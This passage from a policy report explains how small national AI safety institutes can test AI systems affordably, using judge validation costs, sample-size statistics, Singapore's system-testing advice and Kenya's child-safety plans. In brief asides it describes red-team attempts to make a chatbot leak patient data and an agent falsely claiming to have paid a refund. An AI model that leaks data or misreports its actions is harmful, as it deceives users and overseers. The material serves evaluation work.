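Free software and guidance have removed one obstacle for small institutes, but each still has to choose work that suits its staff, computers and legal powers. Many problems in the joint tests came from poor translation, missing local context and unreliable scoring. Fixing these is much cheaper than testing the newest closed models, the work that attracts the most attention.

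### Contributions by what they require

| Main requirement | Possible contribution | Documented case | Out of reach without more money or access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language skill and local knowledge | Translating prompts, marking answers, writing tasks based on local crime and services | Kenya's fraud tasks in the third joint test | Rerunning the tasks on each new model |
| Modest computing power | Repeating a test, or changing its settings, on open-weight models | South Korea's extra runs in the third joint test | Closed models before release; the largest open-weight models |
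| Specialist staff | A benchmark in one field, or written guidance | France's hacking benchmark; Australia's part in the July 2026 guidance | Tests that need secret weapons knowledge |
| Public authority | Incident reports, and tests of systems in local use | Singapore's tests of 30 applications; no case found of a small institute running incident reports | The internals of the model inside a product |

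A team of fluent speakers can help test an automated judge, as well as translate and mark. Vij and colleagues recommend testing the judge with different judge models, different prompt wording, and a prompt in another language. Kiswahili speakers could write the Kiswahili prompt in an afternoon, though somebody else might have to run it.

Local knowledge can also expose faults in a benchmark that others accept. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* describes how Kenyan researchers examined HealthBench, OpenAI's set of medical tests. They objected that it relied on expert opinion instead of stronger evidence, neglected tropical diseases and assumed Western clinical practice. They worked from published documents and did not run a model. They also proposed an alternative based on clinical guidelines, but building it would take resources they had not documented.

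Repeating a test can be fairly cheap if the model is small enough. Gemma 2 27B, used in the second joint test, has 27 billion parameters. At two bytes each, they take up 54 gigabytes, so the model fits on one 80-gigabyte processor. South African universities used even fewer resources to build SAfriSenti, a collection of over 115,000 tweets in five languages for testing whether models can recognise the feeling in a text. They had no dedicated funding and used their own computers and ordinary paid cloud services. Volunteers labelled the tweets, which saved money but limited the collection's size.

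Borrowed computing power is less dependable. IrokoBench, a benchmark in 17 African languages, relied on five separate grants and credit schemes. None of the schemes that the African projects used renews automatically, so a team can publish a good benchmark and then be unable to run it on next year's models. A smaller benchmark is a partial solution. AfroBench, which covers 64 African languages, has a "Lite" version that others can run more cheaply.

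A new institute can start with experienced specialists if its government brings existing teams together. France did this with INESIA, its institute for AI evaluation and security, which groups the national cybersecurity agency, the metrology laboratory LNE and two other public bodies. LNE (2025) reports more than 1,500 AI evaluations in over 15 years of work. That experience probably helped France supply a benchmark to the Network in the same month that LNE announced the new institute.

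Australia's institute contributed to the Network's guidance soon after opening, according to *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2026). In April 2026, Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, agreed with Scale AI, an American company that sells data and testing services, to build a large benchmark on Singapore law. In July, Scale AI (2026) described this as an initial focus, so it is still a plan. A national benchmark like this makes sense because foreign institutes have little reason to write one.

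A government can use its public authority to test the products its citizens use. The Edge Singapore reports that a Singaporean testing programme has covered 30 AI applications, including agents, in 14 sectors since February 2025. IMDA runs the wider effort, so the safety institute deserves only part of the credit. Singapore also plans to accredit private testing firms, which would spread the work across more organisations.

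Incident reports could be just as useful. If a bank reports that its AI agent sent money to a fraudster, an institute can turn the case into a test task and check whether other agents make the same mistake. Canada is still consulting the public on tracking serious AI incidents, through a paper from its innovation ministry (ISED) called *Enhancing trust in artificial intelligence through increased transparency*.

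Some work will remain too expensive for most small institutes. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), a community article on the AI-sharing platform Hugging Face, reports that one run of GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants, can cost $2,829 with a leading model. Ten runs would cost about $28,000. The article also describes a study in which the cost of identical tasks varied 33-fold depending on how the testers set up the agent. A small institute could save a lot of money with a cheaper setup, but might then underestimate what the agent can do.

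More money may not bring early access to models either, since Britain's budget didn't protect its access in September 2026. Pearls and Irritations' *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference*, an Australian opinion piece, argues that Britain gets early access because of its much larger budget, and proposes up to A$100 million a year for Australia's institute. The argument has some merit, because developers have more reason to share a model with testers who can find serious faults.

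### Three essays on testing with limited means

Three members published essays alongside the Network's July 2026 meeting, each on a question members had left open in February. Canada's essay mentions a fourth, by the EU's AI Office, on the opportunities and risks an evaluation should cover.

France's INESIA wrote about what to prioritise when time, computing power, access and expertise are limited. According to UK AISI, INESIA recommends first identifying the decision that the test will inform, who will make it and which results would change it. INESIA then advises evaluators to run a light test, go deeper only if they find something worth investigating, and state the limits of their work.

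Suppose a health ministry is deciding whether to let a chatbot book hospital appointments in Kiswahili. There is little point in testing the chatbot for officials who would approve it whatever the testers found. But if the officials would reject it for revealing one patient's details to another, testers could start with a few dozen attempts to make it do that, and a single success would settle the matter with little work.

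A test that finds nothing is harder to interpret. If the chatbot leaks nothing in 100 independent attempts, its true leak rate could still be as high as about 3% (roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts, at 95% confidence). Ruling out a rate above 1% would take about 300 attempts without a leak. Light tests are therefore much better at finding common faults than at ruling out rare ones.

The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) covers the testing of whole systems, meaning a model together with its filters, tools, data and memory. It explains how the same weakness can have different effects in different products. A model that invents a historical fact may invent a refund policy when used in a customer-service chatbot. An agent could pay the wrong refund, or claim to have paid one when it hasn't.

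The institute advises evaluators to:

- identify what could go wrong and how much harm it would do;
- reach the system in the way its users do, with the same tools and filters, but isolated from live services;
- write tasks that resemble real use, including unclear requests and malicious ones;
- score the steps as well as the result, and check whether an agent did what it claims to have done;
- decide which failures are unacceptable at any rate, and compare the rest with an earlier version, a similar product or a person doing the same job.

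This approach suits a small institute in some ways. Testers often need no access to the model's internals, and a government that buys a system can make testing a condition of the contract. But testers need doctors, lawyers or other specialists to judge the answers, and an operator may insist that testing take place on its premises. The Singaporean institute also acknowledges that results from different deployments are hard to compare. Australia may therefore learn very little from a test of a Kenyan hospital chatbot, even if the test helps Kenya a great deal.

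*What information should AI evaluators share?*, an essay from Canada's ISED, favours publishing as much as possible. At a minimum, evaluators should state the purpose of the test, the method, the exact model and settings, the limits of the results and any conflicts of interest. They should also report a margin of error. If a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, the 95% confidence interval for its score is 74% to 89%, so a rival that scores 87 may be no better. When both models answer the same questions, comparing their answers question by question is more likely to detect a real difference and requires no extra testing.

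ISED would withhold three kinds of material from the public: datasets with dangerous knowledge, methods for defeating safeguards, and a large share of the test questions. Developers could receive the details they need to fix a fault, and trusted bodies such as the Network's members could receive some sensitive findings under controls.

The essay also suggests that an institute could keep a private set of questions in its own language and use it to check whether training on a public benchmark has inflated a model's scores. Even a private set would need some protection, because every test through a company's online service puts the questions on that company's servers.

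### What it costs to check a judge in one language

Checking whether an automated judge agrees with people is one of the most useful things a small institute can do. Suppose its staff want to know whether they can use a judge for Kiswahili without human reviewers, and will accept disagreement on at most 10% of answers.

| Quantity | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to mark | 400 | Assumption |
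| Disagreement between judge and people | 15% | Assumption, equal to the Telugu rate in the second joint test |
| Annotators | Two, who both mark every answer | Assumption |
| Time per answer | 5 minutes | Assumption, for short answers |
| Pay | $10 to $40 an hour | Assumption, not a published wage |
| Model cost per answer | At most $1.84 | Average for 21,730 agent runs, from Hugging Face's total of about $40,000 |

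The 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.15 × 0.85 ÷ 400), or about 3.5 percentage points. The true rate of disagreement is therefore likely to be between 11.5% and 18.5%, so the judge fails the 10% limit. The calculation treats the 400 answers as a random, independent sample. If they come from 200 prompts put to two similar models, the real margin is probably wider.

Two annotators marking 400 answers each, at five minutes an answer, would need about 67 hours in total, less than a working week each. At the assumed rates, that costs between $670 and $2,700. Running the models would add at most about $740, and probably much less, since a single answer takes far fewer steps than an agent's run. The total is at most about $3,400, less than a thousandth of what Australia's institute has to spend in an average year. This excludes the time to write the guide, train the annotators and settle their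 disagreements. If they disagreed on 40 answers and discussed each for ten minutes, they would need another 13 hours between them.

| Answers | Margin of error at 15% disagreement | Annotators' time |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.0 points | 17 hours |
| 400 | 3.5 points | 67 hours |
| 1,600 | 1.7 points | 267 hours |

Following France's advice to start light could save most of this work. If the judge disagreed with people on 25 of the first 100 answers, the range would be about 17% to 33%, which is above the 10% limit, and the staff could reject the judge after 17 hours. If it disagreed on 15, the range would be 8% to 22%, which includes the limit, so they would have a reason to continue.

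Marking agent runs takes longer. At an assumed 20 minutes per run, two annotators who each marked all 400 runs would need about 267 hours in total, and their pay would be most of the cost.

The margin is much wider for the share of unacceptable answers that the judge misses, because the sample is smaller. If 15% of the 400 answers are unacceptable, as they were for one model in the second joint test, the sample is only 60 answers. If the judge catches half of them, the margin is about 13 points either way. Adding prompts that tend to produce unacceptable answers would narrow it, to about 7 points with 200 such answers.

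A second annotator doubles the cost of labelling but gives staff a baseline for the judge. If the two people disagree on 14% of answers and the judge disagrees with them on 15%, the judge is hardly worse than a second person, and the marking guide may be the real problem. The labels can also serve more than one purpose. A statistical method from July 2025, listed on AISI's *Science of Evaluations* page, assesses judges while answering the evaluators' main research question.

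The staff can keep the labelled answers and test every new judge on them for little more than the cost of running the judge. They will still need to label some answers from each new model they test.

### Duplicated work and scarce experts

One objection to more national institutes is that they will repeat one another's work. Some repetition is useful, as the pilot showed when two teams' scores didn't match. But repetition is wasteful when two institutes unknowingly build nearly the same benchmark, or when ten institutes each write a general guide to testing. A public list of planned tests would prevent much of this waste and cost almost nothing.

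Smaller and newer institutes could contribute more by specialising, most obviously by language and field. The Network's current membership leaves gaps, since the joint tests included Hindi, Telugu and Yoruba but neither India nor Nigeria is a member. Members could invite outside teams to take on such languages, as Australia did with researchers from other organisations before it had an institute.

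Singapore and South Korea have shown that two institutes can specialise without a large organisation around them. Baek and colleagues describe their June 2026 test of data leaks as a way to share the expertise each side had built up. Two teams can agree on 12 tasks much faster than ten members can, though the other members then have to wait for the results.

The objection about scarce experts is stronger. A good engineer who joins an institute may leave a hospital, university or cybersecurity team that needs the same skills. Computing power is scarce too. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* cites a UN estimate that only 5% of Africa's AI talent has enough of it. A new institute that hired a dozen scarce experts to repeat British tests might leave the country worse off.

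Much of the work suggested here is less demanding. Marking 400 answers takes fluent speakers a few days, and a doctor could review a hospital chatbot's answers without leaving the hospital. France's model, in which existing bodies contribute their own specialists, also avoids some of the competition for staff. A country would still need at least one or two people of its own who could run a test.

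### Would regional bodies do better?

A regional body could buy one set of processors, employ one engineering team and serve several countries. This suits Africa particularly because languages are shared across borders. Kiswahili, for example, is an official language in Kenya, Tanzania, Uganda and Rwanda, so one set of Kiswahili tests could be useful to all four.

AI4D's *Launch of the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security* (2025) describes a research hub at the University of Cape Town, supported by Canada's International Development Research Centre and Britain's foreign ministry. The hub aims to bring African knowledge and priorities into discussions of AI safety. Outside funding helps it get started, but its priorities could be vulnerable if the funders' priorities change.

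Other bodies overlap with it at least partly. Omelo reports in *Africa seeks control of AI safety as Eswatini launches standards centre* that the new centre aims to reduce dependence on external assessments. Njaaga writes in *Who gets a say as Africa races to write AI rules?* that an African AI council will advise governments on local languages, data ownership and risks to democracy, among other matters. The bodies have different jobs, but they will probably approach many of the same experts and funders. Nobody has yet documented a model evaluation by any of the three.

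A regional body also has weaknesses that money wouldn't fix. It usually can't require a bank in a member country to report an incident or open its systems to testers. Governments may hesitate to give it information about their own security. The EU's AI Office has far stronger legal powers than any African regional body, and Germany still decided it needed a national institute.

The best arrangement is probably for countries to share processors, engineers and test software, which are expensive and work the same way everywhere, while each government keeps its incident reports, its powers over local companies and the final say on which risks matter most. A joint body would need written rules that let every member run its own tests on the shared machines. Otherwise the host country would have the kind of control over its neighbours' work that Singapore had over Kenya's tasks in the third joint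 test.

### Kenya's African initiative

Kenya announced in September 2026 that it would take a leading role in AI safety in Africa, focusing particularly on children. Capital FM Kenya's *Kenya to lead African AI safety initiative* (2026) reports that the technology envoy, Philip Thigo, was working with other countries on a declaration about cooperation. Thigo traced the momentum to a session between President Ruto and President Macron of France at a summit in Nairobi. Child safety also came up at the Africa Forward Summit there, which *Why African presidents are now racing on AI infrastructure* (Ndege, 2026) dates to 12 May.

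The declaration was still being prepared when the news appeared on 17 September. Capital FM Kenya names Australia and the United Kingdom among the countries involved, but no African partner. It mentions no budget, text, signing date, or plan for tests or a regional institute, so the "African initiative" is for now more an ambition than an organisation.

Kenya has taken some related steps:

- In 2026 Thigo's office helped to host a session in Geneva on putting AI evaluations and standards into practice. IDinsight's *Governing AI* (2026) lists the Kenyan and Gambian missions among the other hosts.
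- On 22 September Kenya signed its declaration with Anthropic in New York, on the margins of the UN General Assembly, according to Capital FM Kenya's *Kenya, Anthropic sign framework for responsible AI cooperation* (2026). Nyambura, in *Kenya signs AI deal with Claude to boost public-sector skills*, lists safety among its subjects, along with skills, research and public-sector uses.

Neither step created an African testing programme, but the Geneva session shows that Kenya can work with at least one other African government on the subject. If Kenyan researchers later tested an Anthropic model under the declaration, they should disclose the relationship, as Canada's essay recommends.

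Child safety is a sensible place to start because it depends heavily on local knowledge. Kenyan teachers and child-protection workers know how teenagers write, which apps they use and how adults try to deceive them online. They could help write 100 test conversations in Kiswahili, English and Sheng, the slang of young Nairobians, and try them on chatbots that children can already use. This testing would need no early access to models and little computing power.

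Australia and Britain could run the conversations on more models, which would save Kenya money but leave it dependent on others to repeat the test. Kenya could ask for more lasting support, such as a few years of paid computing time and help training two engineers. It could then repeat the test itself when the chatbots change and let other African countries add their own languages.
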